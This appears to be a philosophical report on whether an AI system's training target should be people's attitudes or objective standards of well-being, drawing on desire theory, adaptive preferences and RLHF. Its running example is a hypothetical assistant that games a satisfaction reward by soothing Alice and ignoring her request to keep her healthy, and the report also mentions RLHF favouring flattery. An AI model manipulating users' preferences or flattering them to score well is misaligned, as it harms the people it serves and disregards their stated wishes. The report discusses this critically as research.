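# Should a capable AI serve what people want or what is good for them? Manipulable preferences and misspecified objective standards

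## Two kinds of target and what an optimizer does with them

To build an AI system that benefits a person, developers need a target, which is a definition of benefit that they can score. The target can refer to the person's own attitudes, meaning what she wants, likes, approves of or is satisfied with. Or it can refer to a standard that holds whatever she thinks about it, such as her health or how much she knows. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have long argued over this choice, usually with a friend, a doctor or a government as the benefactor. The choice now has practical importance in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, because developers train systems by turning a target into a number and searching for behaviour that raises it.

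*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse if she later requests unhealthy food. The developers, however, trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing Alice's worries leaves her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy routine. Alice really does end up satisfied, so the assistant has met its training objective, but the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

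If the developers instead score the same assistant on Alice's health, soothing her no longer raises its score by itself, but someone has to define health. If they use only her weight, the assistant can score well while Alice eats too little. If they add blood pressure, they still have to decide whether dread at every mealtime counts against the result, and by how much.

The health-scored assistant pursues Alice's health because health is good for her. An assistant that pursues her health because she asked for it is still serving an attitude, the one she had at the start. The two would behave in much the same way in this story, but quite differently if Alice had begun by asking for fast food every night.

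### Scanlon's distinction

In *Preference and Urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) examined the standards that moral theories use to compare what an action does for different people. He called a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. By a subjective standard, the man's claim to other people's help with the monument is at least as strong as his claim to help with food, because he ranks the monument higher. Scanlon thought that hardly anyone judges such claims this way. He argued that we seem to use objective criteria, although he found the reasons for using them inconclusive and possibly circular. A defender of preferences can reply that if the monument matters most to the man, it ought to matter most to anyone who cares about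 his interests.

The distinction needs two adjustments for the design of AI systems. First, developers score systems on several attitudes besides preference, including satisfaction and approval, so an *attitude-based target* is a goal that refers to what a person wants, likes, approves of or is satisfied with. An *objective target* is a goal that refers to a standard of benefit independent of those attitudes. Second, Scanlon's word "solely" puts every mixture on the objective side, so he would count a score that gave half its weight to Alice's health and half to her wishes as objective. Mixtures behave differently enough to need a separate name, so this report calls them *hybrid targets*.

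### Three accounts of well-being

Choosing a target raises the question of what benefit is. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing actually happens, whether or not the person feels anything. Desire satisfaction therefore differs from the feeling of satisfaction that Alice's assistant maximizes. Alice could feel entirely satisfied while her desire to be well goes unfulfilled, because she wrongly believes that she is well. The theory appeals to people because it seems hard to benefit someone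 by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The obvious problem is that desires can be misinformed. Heathwood imagines someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a cherry allergy. Many desire theorists respond by counting only *idealised preferences*, what the person would want under better conditions such as full information. Heathwood points to a simpler reply, that eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad on balance because it frustrates so many of his later desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike.

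Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, for example, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The standard objection is that pleasure can depend on deception. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) described someone who is happy only because he does not know that his seemingly devoted friends are frauds, and judged that life worse for him than an equally happy one with real friends.

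Hedonism is hard to classify as subjective or objective. Scanlon counts it as objective because hedonists deny that getting what one wants makes life better unless it affects one's experience. Heathwood lists some versions as subjective, and on one view of pleasure, enjoying an experience is the same as wanting to be having it. For an AI system, the classification probably matters less than how the system can raise its score. If developers score it on Alice's good feelings, it can influence those feelings directly, much as it can influence her approval.

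An objective list theorist holds that at least some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she values them. *Adaptation and illness severity* identifies this independence from attitudes as the feature that objective list theories share; most of them also list several goods. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which considers aligning AI with what is best for a person "objectively speaking", is fairly hopeful about drawing up such a list, on the grounds that disagreement about the nature of well-being is relatively narrow and most people accept some core elements, with variation across times and places. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) puts more weight on the difficulties, including who gets to write the list and whether it is permissible to treat a person's contrary preferences as mistakes.

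In ordinary lives the three accounts rarely disagree by much. Nearly everybody wants friends and enjoys having them. Heathwood suggests that this near-universal desire may be why friendship and knowledge look like objective goods in the first place, and to test the idea he has to imagine a strange person with no interest in either. A capable AI system makes that strange person less of a curiosity, since a system that can shape what Alice wants might produce someone like her. (Philosophers already worry about something similar without any AI in the picture, under the name of adaptive preferences: preferences that people form in response to the options they happen to have.)

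Scanlon also argues in his lecture that a person running her own life has little use for a theory of well-being. She has reasons to see her friends or finish her work, and gains nothing by adding that these raise her well-being. The concept matters more to a third party who wants to do her good. An AI assistant is such a third party, but while a friend can rely on a rough sense of how she is doing, the developers who train the assistant need something they can score.

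### Standard, indicator and judge

A scored target has three layers that are easy to confuse. The *standard* is what counts as benefit, the *indicator* is what someone measures, and the *judge* is the person or system that decides whether the measure is met. When the developers score Alice's assistant on satisfaction, the standard is how satisfied she is, the indicator might be a rating she gives each week, and the judge is Alice.

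The history of welfare economics shows how an indicator of welfare can become the standard for it. According to Heathwood, early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consists of states of consciousness. They could not measure these states, so Pigou proposed to estimate them indirectly, using money to measure people's desires and aversions. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took well-being to be preference satisfaction itself.

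People overlook the judge more often than any other layer, and medicine provides a good example. Many public health systems measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2017), in *Cost-equivalence and Pluralism in Publicly-funded Health-care Systems*, imagine a patient named Jim who faces major surgery and dreads a blood transfusion. Jim wants erythropoietin, a drug that would reduce his chance of needing one. British guidance is against giving it to patients who, like Jim, are not anaemic. Even for mildly anaemic patients awaiting orthopaedic surgery, one assessment put the extra cost at £1,235 per patient for a gain of 0.00006 QALYs. That is more than £20 million per QALY, and the body that issues the guidance does not usually recommend treatments that cost more than £20,000 to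 £30,000 per QALY.

The standard here is health, so Jim cannot raise the drug's score by wanting it more. Wilkinson and Savulescu note that the "quality" in a quality-adjusted life year typically comes from members of the general public, who rate how valuable survival would be in various states of health. The target therefore has an objective standard but relies on strangers' attitudes to judge it. Estimates can differ significantly when researchers use a different method or ask a different population.

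So calling a target "objective" without saying which layer the word describes can cause confusion. *Determinants of Well-Being* finds the same confusion in well-being research, where "subjective" and "objective" sometimes describe the theory and sometimes the method of assessment.

Separating the judge from the standard also answers a question that Scanlon says some student in his ethics course always asks: who's to decide what makes a life better? In an extract in Harvard Magazine's *A glimpse of Thomas M. Scanlon Jr.'s courses on issues in ethics*, he replies that nobody has the authority to settle it. The US Supreme Court can make something the law by deciding that it is, but nobody, including Alice, can make a life the best one for her that way, although others generally shouldn't interfere with her choice. Training an AI system gives the judge something close to this authority, though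 only over the score, because the system gets credit for any answer the judge marks as good, whether or not the judge was right.

### Reward and the optimizer

An *optimizer* is any agent or process that searches for the actions that score highest on a target. A health service that picks treatments by cost per QALY is partly an optimizer, though it also has other priorities, such as equal access. An AI system in training fits the definition more closely.

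The basic method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trying actions and having them scored. Carroll and colleagues use the standard formalism, in which the system at each step is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and reaches a new state *s′*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives that step a numerical *reward*. The system's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole run, E[Σ *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)]. For Alice's assistant, the state might include what she has eaten and what she last said, and an action might be its next message.

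Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week of encouragement earns a satisfaction rating of 6 out of 10 and a week of soothing earns 8. The training process tries some of each, shifts the policy towards whatever scored better, and repeats. After enough rounds, the assistant soothes Alice nearly all the time. This happens without anyone telling it to soothe her or deciding to disregard her health, because her health was never part of the rating. If the developers give the same process a blood pressure reading to lower, it will shift the policy towards whatever lowers the reading, which may or may not make Alice healthier.

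People cannot rate every message that a system produces in training, so developers often collect a sample of human judgments, fit a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, applies this method to systems such as chatbots. In a common version, the chatbot writes several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to those choices and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The people choosing are often hired raters rather than the chatbot's future users, so "human feedback" need not come from the person the system is supposed to benefit.

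Reward can represent people's health as easily as what they like, but in practice it has mostly represented what they like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an approach based on human preferences, often called "reward" or "utility", as dominant in both the theory and the practice of alignment. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also treats RLHF as a technique for satisfying preferences, and warns that users may prefer flattery to truth. The same training method can also be used with an objective standard. Developers could ask raters which of two answers is medically correct, regardless of which they like, though the reward would still depend on the raters' opinions.

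### The question

The damage a badly chosen target does depends on how capable the optimizer pursuing it is. An assistant that cannot predict Alice's reactions may never discover that soothing her works, and its developers may conclude that satisfaction was a good target. A fair comparison therefore assumes the same capable optimizer for each target, one that can predict how people will respond, try many approaches, and find routes to a high score that its developers did not foresee. We can then ask which kind of target, attitude-based or objective, goes wrong more easily, and how badly.

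Each kind of target has its own weakness. A system can meet an attitude-based target by changing the attitudes. An objective target carries a *specification burden*, which is the work of stating the standard completely and correctly and the risk of failing to. Its indicators are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. How easily a target fails depends on how ordinary the circumstances are in which its weakness shows, and on how much searching the system has to do to find it. How badly it fails depends on how far the person ends up from being better off, and on whether anyone can still notice the failure and correct it.

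Comparing the two kinds of target is awkward however we define them, because judging that a target went wrong requires some idea of what going right would have been, and theories of well-being disagree about that. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can agree that the assistant did Alice no good if it leaves her ill, in pain and wishing that she were not. The case is harder if Alice eats fast food and is content. A hedonist may see little to regret as long as the contentment lasts, an objective list theorist who counts health as a good sees a loss, and a desire theorist has to decide whether what Alice wanted at the start still counts.

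## Satisfying a preference by changing the person instead of the world

Suppose that the soothing does more than make Alice content, and she now truly wants the fast food she is eating. Judged by her present preferences, she is doing well. A desire theorist who thinks the assistant has nevertheless failed her has to find something wrong with a short argument:

1. What benefits a person is having satisfied preferences.
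2. A preference counts as satisfied when the world matches it.
3. Someone can produce that match from either side, by changing the world to suit the preference or by changing the preference to suit the world.
4. So changing a person's preferences benefits her as much as changing the world does, as long as she ends up with equally satisfied preferences.

The usual unease about this argument concerns *direction of fit*. Philosophers say that beliefs should fit the world, whereas the world should fit desires. A man who believes his kitchen is on fire, and sets fire to it to make his belief true, has this backwards. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, notes that we may react similarly to someone who gets satisfied desires by acquiring ones she knows she can satisfy, and that this can look like "a kind of cheating". But if satisfied preferences are all that benefits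 a person, it is hard to say what she has done wrong. The political philosopher John Rawls made this complaint against utilitarians in 1982, arguing that people who care only about satisfaction must be ready to drop even their loyalties when they expect new ones to bring more of it.

### When changing the preference seems right

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke examines the argument as it applies to preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximizes overall preference satisfaction. On a *world-directed* reading, we should satisfy people's existing preferences by changing the facts, such as by giving food to Ben, who is starving. On a *preference-directed* reading, we should change people's preferences to suit the facts, such as by persuading Ben to want to die. Zinke dismisses the preference-directed reading as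 a complete theory, but thinks the world-directed reading is wrong too. She defends a liberal version that allows both methods, because only the total amount of preference satisfaction matters to preference utilitarians.

She supports it with two cases. In the first, your teenage daughter Ann longs to be a pop star, but her voice is terrible and singing lessons won't help. If you want her preferences to be satisfied, you can only try to change them, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport. In the second, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea, but they can afford only one trip and definitely want to go together. If they ask you what to do, you should try to change one of their preferences, because both can't be satisfied as they stand.

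These cases do show that changing the person instead of the world is not wrong in itself. I doubt they show that the gain in satisfaction makes the change right, because both involve very gentle methods. Ann's parents offer her other activities and leave her to take to them or not. The couple asked for help, and each presumably wants the other to enjoy the trip, so a change of mind would serve preferences they already have. Neither is true of Alice, whose assistant did the opposite of what she asked.

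### Preferences about one's own preferences

Alice's request suggests an obvious defence. People have *higher-order preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to interfere with that ambition. If tampering with the first preference frustrates the second, it may not raise her overall satisfaction.

Zinke replies that this only affects the order of work. Anyone who wants to change Ann's ambition should first remove her wish that nobody interfere with it. If a third-order preference protects that wish, they should remove the third-order preference before either of the others, and so on down from the top. If the hierarchy has no top, they should change all the relevant preferences at once. At no point does Ann hold a preference that someone is violating. (This assumes that a preference stops counting once she no longer has it, which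 many philosophers deny.)

Zinke admits one exception, which is that Ann might have a preference that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with any of her preferences, including this one. This preference has no place in the hierarchy, and nobody can remove it without violating it. But it is still only one preference, and satisfying all the others could outweigh it. Voorhoeve proposes judging a person's welfare partly by whether she has the preferences she wants to have, but also finds that this measure runs into great difficulty once her wishes about which preferences to have can change.

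The best-known case about unwanted preferences is in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you do not fulfil it within an hour. You will always have ample supplies, and you will feel nothing from the injections or their after-effects. On what Parfit calls a summative theory, which adds up the strength of all fulfilled desires and subtracts that of unfulfilled ones, he has done you a favour. To use invented numbers, a craving of strength 10 fulfilled every day for a year adds 3,650, while a wish of strength 3 not to be an addict, unfulfilled every day, subtracts only 1,095.

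Parfit finds this implausible, and considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony strongly wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since without it the state would not be painful. Ignoring the desire would imply that agony isn't bad for her. Parfit instead counts only *global* preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole or about one's whole life. You would prefer not to become an addict and would later prefer to stop being one, so on this view the injections do not benefit you.

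Heathwood doubts that the case is possible as described. If you badly want the injection, know that you are getting it and still want it while it happens, it is hard to see how you could fail to enjoy it. If you do enjoy it, your "addiction" resembles a taste for morning coffee that a friend has given you. This seems to me a good reply to the case, though not to the worry behind it. Parfit's solution has a more serious limit because it relies on you still regretting the addiction after the injection. If the drug also made you glad to be an addict, your later global preferences would favour it.

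Heathwood discusses a very similar case in which a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which you want now. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want them and stop you missing your old life. Heathwood would turn the offer down, but he accepts that the new life would be better for him if it fulfilled more of the desires he would have in it.

### The preference adjustment machine

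Zinke objects to unlimited preference change by imagining a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates preferences of maximal strength for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, a person plugged into the machine will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everyone in would maximize preference satisfaction among existing people, so liberal preference utilitarians should conclude that we are morally obliged to plug in ourselves and everyone else. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, even if the machine can only alter existing preferences and not create new ones. She says the rest of her paper will not interest readers who don't mind the result.

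The natural repair is to satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This rule gives the intuitive answer about both the would-be pop star and the machine. Zinke's difficulty is that a preference utilitarian has no grounds for adopting it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that helping Alice to get what she now wants would produce 8 units of satisfaction and adjusging her wants would produce 10. Following the rule would mean helping her and losing 2 units. There would be no loss if the two options tied, but we need the rule most when they don't. To justify the loss, we would probably appeal to her autonomy, or to her being the author of her own preferences, but a theory on which satisfaction is the only good has no natural place for either.

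The rule also depends on what counts as impossible. Zinke has in mind hopeless ambitions and direct conflicts, but a benefactor has a motive to call a preference impossible to satisfy when it is only difficult.

### The desire machine

Zinke asks what is morally right, whereas Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, asks whether a similar device would be good for its user. Forrester models the case on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that could simulate any experience you wanted. Most people judge that plugging in would not be good for them, even though it would be very pleasant. Desire theorists can agree, because most of what you want does not actually happen while you are in the machine. They can't give that answer about the desire machine, which uses minor neurosurgery to make you desire everything that actually happens and then returns you to the real world.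 Your desires are satisfied and you enjoy life, so hedonists and desire theorists should both recommend it. Forrester thinks they would be wrong, since you would lose any motivation to act and slide into "a pitiable lethargy".

To explain why, a desire theorist needs a way to tell good changes of desire from bad ones. One option is to judge each change by the desires you had before it. But people tend to bring about what they desire, so if you stop desiring something, it becomes less likely to happen. Judged by your earlier desires, almost any loss of desire is therefore a mistake, even a child's loss of the desire to be an astronaut. Judging by the desires you have afterwards avoids this problem but permits too many changes. If you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, either choice would be right by the desire it gave you, and the obvious tie-breaker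 is that the desire to take up woodworking is easier to satisfy. By the same reasoning, the best desires to acquire are those already satisfied, which are the ones the machine supplies.

A desire theorist might look for a middle way in coherence. Perhaps a change is rational if it makes your desires hang together better, for example by removing a desire for something you know to be impossible. The machine's wholesale replacement would then fail, because the new desires do not grow out of the old ones. Forrester has three objections:

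- When we make our beliefs coherent, observation keeps supplying new information that ties them to the world. Desires have no clear equivalent. If we use people's judgments of the lives they have lived instead, the machine's users will judge theirs to be excellent.
- Coherence gives the wrong answers elsewhere. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, yet the change was perfectly appropriate. A person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent.
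- The most a coherence test can show is that you ought not to enter. It leaves you better off inside, because more of your desires are satisfied there.

The last objection matters most for anyone designing an AI's objective, because a system scored on how well off people are would still get its highest score from the machine.

Forrester's own proposal starts from the idea that desires, like other attitudes, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and belief is fitting if its object is true. A desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting to the degree that the object is desirable. On this view, well-being is a weighted sum of satisfied desires, with more fitting desires counting for more. The machine's users come to desire every injustice that happens, but those desires are unfitting, so satisfying them adds little or nothing to the users' well-being.

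Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may still do you some good, so he needs a further rule to stop many barely fitting desires from outweighing a few fitting ones. Suppose you have ten satisfied desires with a fittingness of 0.8 each, for a total of 8. If the machine replaces them with a hundred desires averaging 0.05, your total falls to 5 and you should stay out. With a thousand such desires, it rises to 50. An optimizer could also install only desires for good things that already exist, such as the health of strangers. That seems a much less horrible fate, but your score would still rise without anyone acting on what you wanted before.

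Forrester concedes that fittingness departs from pure subjectivism. What is desirable can vary with the individual (dog food is desirable for his dog but not for him), but it does not depend on what the individual actually desires. Someone therefore has to specify which desires are fitting, and how fitting, which is part of the difficulty of specifying an objective target. Other theories that combine wanting with worth have the same problem.

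### Which premise to give up

In *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...* (2024), Heathwood argues that, as far as self-interest goes, changing your desires to fit the world is as good as changing the world to fit your desires. He is responding to Dale Dorsey, who imagines Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, or she can take a pill that will make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. Heathwood suspects that our dislike of mind-altering pills and our sense that being an astronaut is the greater achievement are distorting our judgment. So he imagines Riesen, who is choosing between white and gray for his house. Riesen now prefers white but would come to prefer gray if he thought for longer. He will be happy with either, so it surely doesn't matter whether he thinks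 for longer.

I find Riesen convincing about prudence, but in his example he changes his own mind about something trivial by reflecting on it. We can learn little from that about a change someone else makes in him because it is the easiest way to get credit for benefiting him.

A defender of the claim that satisfied preferences benefit people might resist the conclusion by reinterpreting that claim. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, distinguishes two versions of it. If Ronnie wants to dance, the good thing for him may be the dancing, or it may be the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. Van Weelden prefers the first version, which helps to explain the unease about machines that produce matches between desires and the world, since on that version the match itself is not the good. But he grants that the two versions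 may imply the same level of well-being for everyone, so the user of the desire machine could be just as well off on either.

Dietz examines a stronger revision, which he calls the reactive view and traces to the political philosopher Brian Barry. On this view, we benefit people by satisfying desires they already have, but not by creating new desires and satisfying those. The view handles Parfit's drug case well, but it is hard to state as a theory of well-being. If someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, buying her the book then seems undeniably to benefit her. Dietz tries several ways to accommodate this. One is to say that a frustrated desire is bad for a person and satisfying it only cancels the harm, but this implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born. Another is to ignore the desire only from the point of view of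 whoever can decide whether to create it. How well off the woman is would then depend on whose point of view we take, so a bystander could truthfully say that the hypnotist does her good by hypnotizing her, but the hypnotist could not. The reactive view also makes it hard to explain how we benefit people through ordinary kindnesses, such as introducing a friend to a hobby he will come to love.

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey (2018) keeps the account of well-being but changes the account of what we have reason to do. As Dietz explains it, you have a self-interested reason to do something only if it promotes what you desire independently of doing it. Dietz objects that on this view you can have most reason to choose the option that leaves you worse off. Heathwood adds the case of Steven, who lives in cold Fargo and is too depressed to care about the weather. Either of two drugs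 would cure him, but as a side effect one would make him like the cold and the other would make him like the heat. He should obviously take the first, but he would have the preference that makes it the better choice only if he took it.

Zinke's rule of priority works better in Steven's case. Both drugs give him everything he now wants, so the preferences he will acquire can decide between them. If a defender of preference satisfaction has to give something up, I think it should be the claim that only satisfaction counts, which kept her from adopting Zinke's rule. She can then admit that the machine's users are well off by her theory and still object, on grounds of autonomy, to what someone did to them. Dietz allows for such reasons but warns that they must be weighed against reasons of well-being, and may be outweighed if the gain is large enough. The machine offers the largest possible gain,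 so for her objection to hold, autonomy would have to limit what a benefactor may do no matter how much satisfaction results.

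## Adaptive preferences and the case against letting attitudes define benefit

People adapt their wants to their circumstances even when no machine influences them. A man who cannot afford to travel loses interest in travelling, and a woman who misses a promotion decides the job was never worth having. Each now has one fewer unsatisfied preference, and so is better off if benefit is only the satisfaction of preferences. Several philosophers and economists think this everyday process is a better reason to stop defining benefit by what people want than any thought experiment about surgery.

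### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named the process. In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a nearly starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and says they are too green. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asks what the fox loses if someone keeps the grapes from him. A utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied wants must answer that he loses nothing, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was already convinced that he would not get them, so it is circular to defend his exclusion by citing his preference. In an earlier essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), Elster presents this as a problem for every variety of utilitarianism, whether total or average, act or rule.

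An *adaptive preference*, in Elster's sense, is one that a person forms or changes because of which options are open to her, through a process she neither plans nor notices. Someone who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city may instead have learned what city life is like. Elster's test is whether the change would reverse if the options did. If she returned to the village and soon preferred it again, she was adapting each time, whereas a preference based on experience of both places should survive the move back.

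In *character planning*, a person deliberately works on her own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Elster accepts that someone can become freer by learning to embrace the inevitable. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, points out two features of the unplanned process in Elster's examples. The fox belittles what he can't have instead of learning to like what he can, and he tends to work up more scorn than his peace of mind requires.

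In adaptation, a constraint produces the preference. Precommitment reverses this order, as when Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because of what he wanted. Manipulation differs from adaptation in that someone else must bring about the change in preference. Elster recognises that a resigned population suits its rulers, but he warns against inferring that the rulers caused the resignation, because people can become resigned on their own.

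He also states a formal condition for autonomous preferences. If a person faces one set of options, S₁, and later a different set, S₂, there should be no pair of options *x* and *y* such that she strictly prefers *x* to *y* under S₁ and strictly prefers *y* to *x* under S₂. Her preference may fade into indifference, but it must not reverse. A fox may therefore stop caring about grapes, but he violates the condition if he comes to prefer going without them to eating them.

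The argument also applies when options expand. Elster considers the Industrial Revolution, which may have given people more while making them want more still. With invented numbers, suppose that villagers want five things and have all five, and that after moving to an industrial town they want ten and have seven. They have gained two things they want, but the share of their wants that they satisfy has fallen from 100 to 70 percent, and they may well be less content. A target that penalises frustration would keep them in the village. (A target that simply counted satisfied wants would favour the town, so a lot depends on how the score treats the three things they lack.)

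Elster takes people's wants seriously, but he asks where they came from before relying on them. He does not conclude that benefit needs an objective standard.

### From deprivation to an independent standard

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen goes further, arguing that inequality often survives by "making allies out of the deprived". A person with little hope of change has good reason to enjoy small mercies and want only what she can get, because this spares her disappointment. Her deprivation then barely shows on a scale of happiness or desire fulfilment. Some scholars had claimed that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing her family's, and had concluded that the idea of personal welfare might not apply in such a society. Sen replies that this outlook helps unequal households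 to last, and that hunger and illness are bad for her whether or not she has any view about her own welfare. He would judge her well-being by what she is able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame.

Sen also describes how the attitude can deepen the deprivation. He treats family life as partly a bargain, and predicts that a person who gives little weight to her own well-being in judging her interests will get a worse deal. In a household with ten portions of food, for example, the husband might want seven and the wife, who is used to eating last, might want three. If they divide the food by preference, both get what they want and she is underfed. Sen expects such disadvantages to compound, because whoever does worse in one round tends to get less education and paid work, and so bargains from a weaker position in the next.

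Sen finds evidence that something is wrong in sex ratios, which don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries as a whole had 97. At the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. A satisfaction survey would miss these women because only survivors can answer it.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who shares Sen's approach, argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that any defence of universal norms must treat some of the things people desire as more central than others, and that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. Her longer chapter of the same title describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She only later came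 to think that her husband was violating her rights, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum also describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water, but did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government programme gave them information, after which they became more discontented.

Unlike the fox, who gave up something he had wanted, the women in Andhra Pradesh had never wanted better conditions, so they had no earlier preference to restore. Nussbaum therefore judges preferences by their content, using a list of central human capabilities. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, discusses this approach as a form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever people think of them.

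Vasanti's case gives fairly weak support to an independent standard. She found the beatings painful and bad all along, so a hedonist or a desire theorist can count them against her marriage without consulting a list. She may have stayed because she saw no other way to have a home and an income, and someone who prefers a violent marriage to destitution does not necessarily prefer violence. The women in Andhra Pradesh are a harder case for a theory of actual desires. But they did want clean water once they had the information, so a theory of idealised preferences would reach the same verdict as Nussbaum's list.

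### What the health surveys measure

Sen and Nussbaum also rely on surveys in which people rate their own health. The best known, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal 1949), was carried out near Calcutta the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about one in forty of the widows. Yet Sen had good reason to think that the widows were more deprived. He later compared Indian states in the same way. Self-reported illness was highest in Kerala, where nearly all young people could read and life expectancy was about 74, and lowest in Bihar, which was far poorer and had a lower life expectancy.

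Later tests of the pattern have had mixed results. If Sen is right, disadvantaged people should fail to notice or report their illnesses. Subramanian and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found the reverse in Indian data, with poorer people more likely to report illness and poor health. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* found no significant difference between wealth groups. But Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared self-reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the self-reports substantially understated both. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, though, so people can easily be unaware of it without having adapted to anything.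 Kerala's figures may also partly reflect an older population that sees more doctors.

Even if every survey had supported Sen, the surveys could show only that self-reports are a poor measure of health, not that the widows of Singur had stopped wanting to be healthy. A desire theorist can accept all the figures and still hold that illness frustrated what those women wanted. Breakey separates several psychological processes that the literature often conflates, including *learned helplessness*. A person who has found that nothing she does improves her situation stops acting on her desires, but she still has them and is not happy. If that describes many deprived people, the problem is that questions about satisfaction do not reveal what they want, and better questions might.

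### Is adaptation what goes wrong?

Some people's preferences really do change, but that alone doesn't show that the new ones are a bad guide to what benefits them. Breakey points out that Nussbaum herself accepts one harmless case of adaptation, in which children give up the wish to fly and are better off for it.

Donald Bruckner defends many more adaptive preferences than this. According to Breakey, Bruckner thinks that how a person acquired a preference matters less than whether she could autonomously keep it, and that an adaptive preference is rational if she would endorse it after examining it. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She now loves the game, and stopping her from playing would be a real loss to her.

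The main attraction of Bruckner's test is that it lets the person herself judge her preferences. But the result depends heavily on what counts as reflection. Vasanti might well have endorsed staying with her husband if a few minutes' thought is enough, but hardly anyone's preferences would pass if the test requires full information about every alternative. Bruckner grants that the notion of reflection needs more work.

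Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad preferences, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad. Two women might both prefer to eat last and least, the first because she grew up with too little food to go round, and the second, who grew up with plenty, because she read a religious book. If the first woman's preference is a bad guide to her good because it leaves her malnourished, so is the second's, although no shortage produced it. And a child who stops wanting to fly because it is impossible has an adaptive preference with nothing wrong with it.

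Dorsey's point is a problem for the argument from adaptation to an objective standard. If malnourishment is what makes the preference bad, the argument already assumes an objective standard, and explaining how the preference adapted adds little. Someone who doubted that nutrition is good for people regardless of their attitudes would still doubt it after hearing that explanation.

Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, answers Dorsey by looking for a mistake in how preferences adapt. He argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational, at least on the face of it, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For instance, a wife might say throughout her marriage that she stays because her husband respects her. If "respect" once meant that he listened to her and now means only that he does not hit her, she has changed the meaning of her reason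 to fit what she gets. We can diagnose this without a list of goods, by comparing what she meant then with what she means now. But the diagnosis would not cover someone who never had the richer meaning in mind. People's concepts also change when they learn something, so we would still have to tell a distorted meaning from an improved one.

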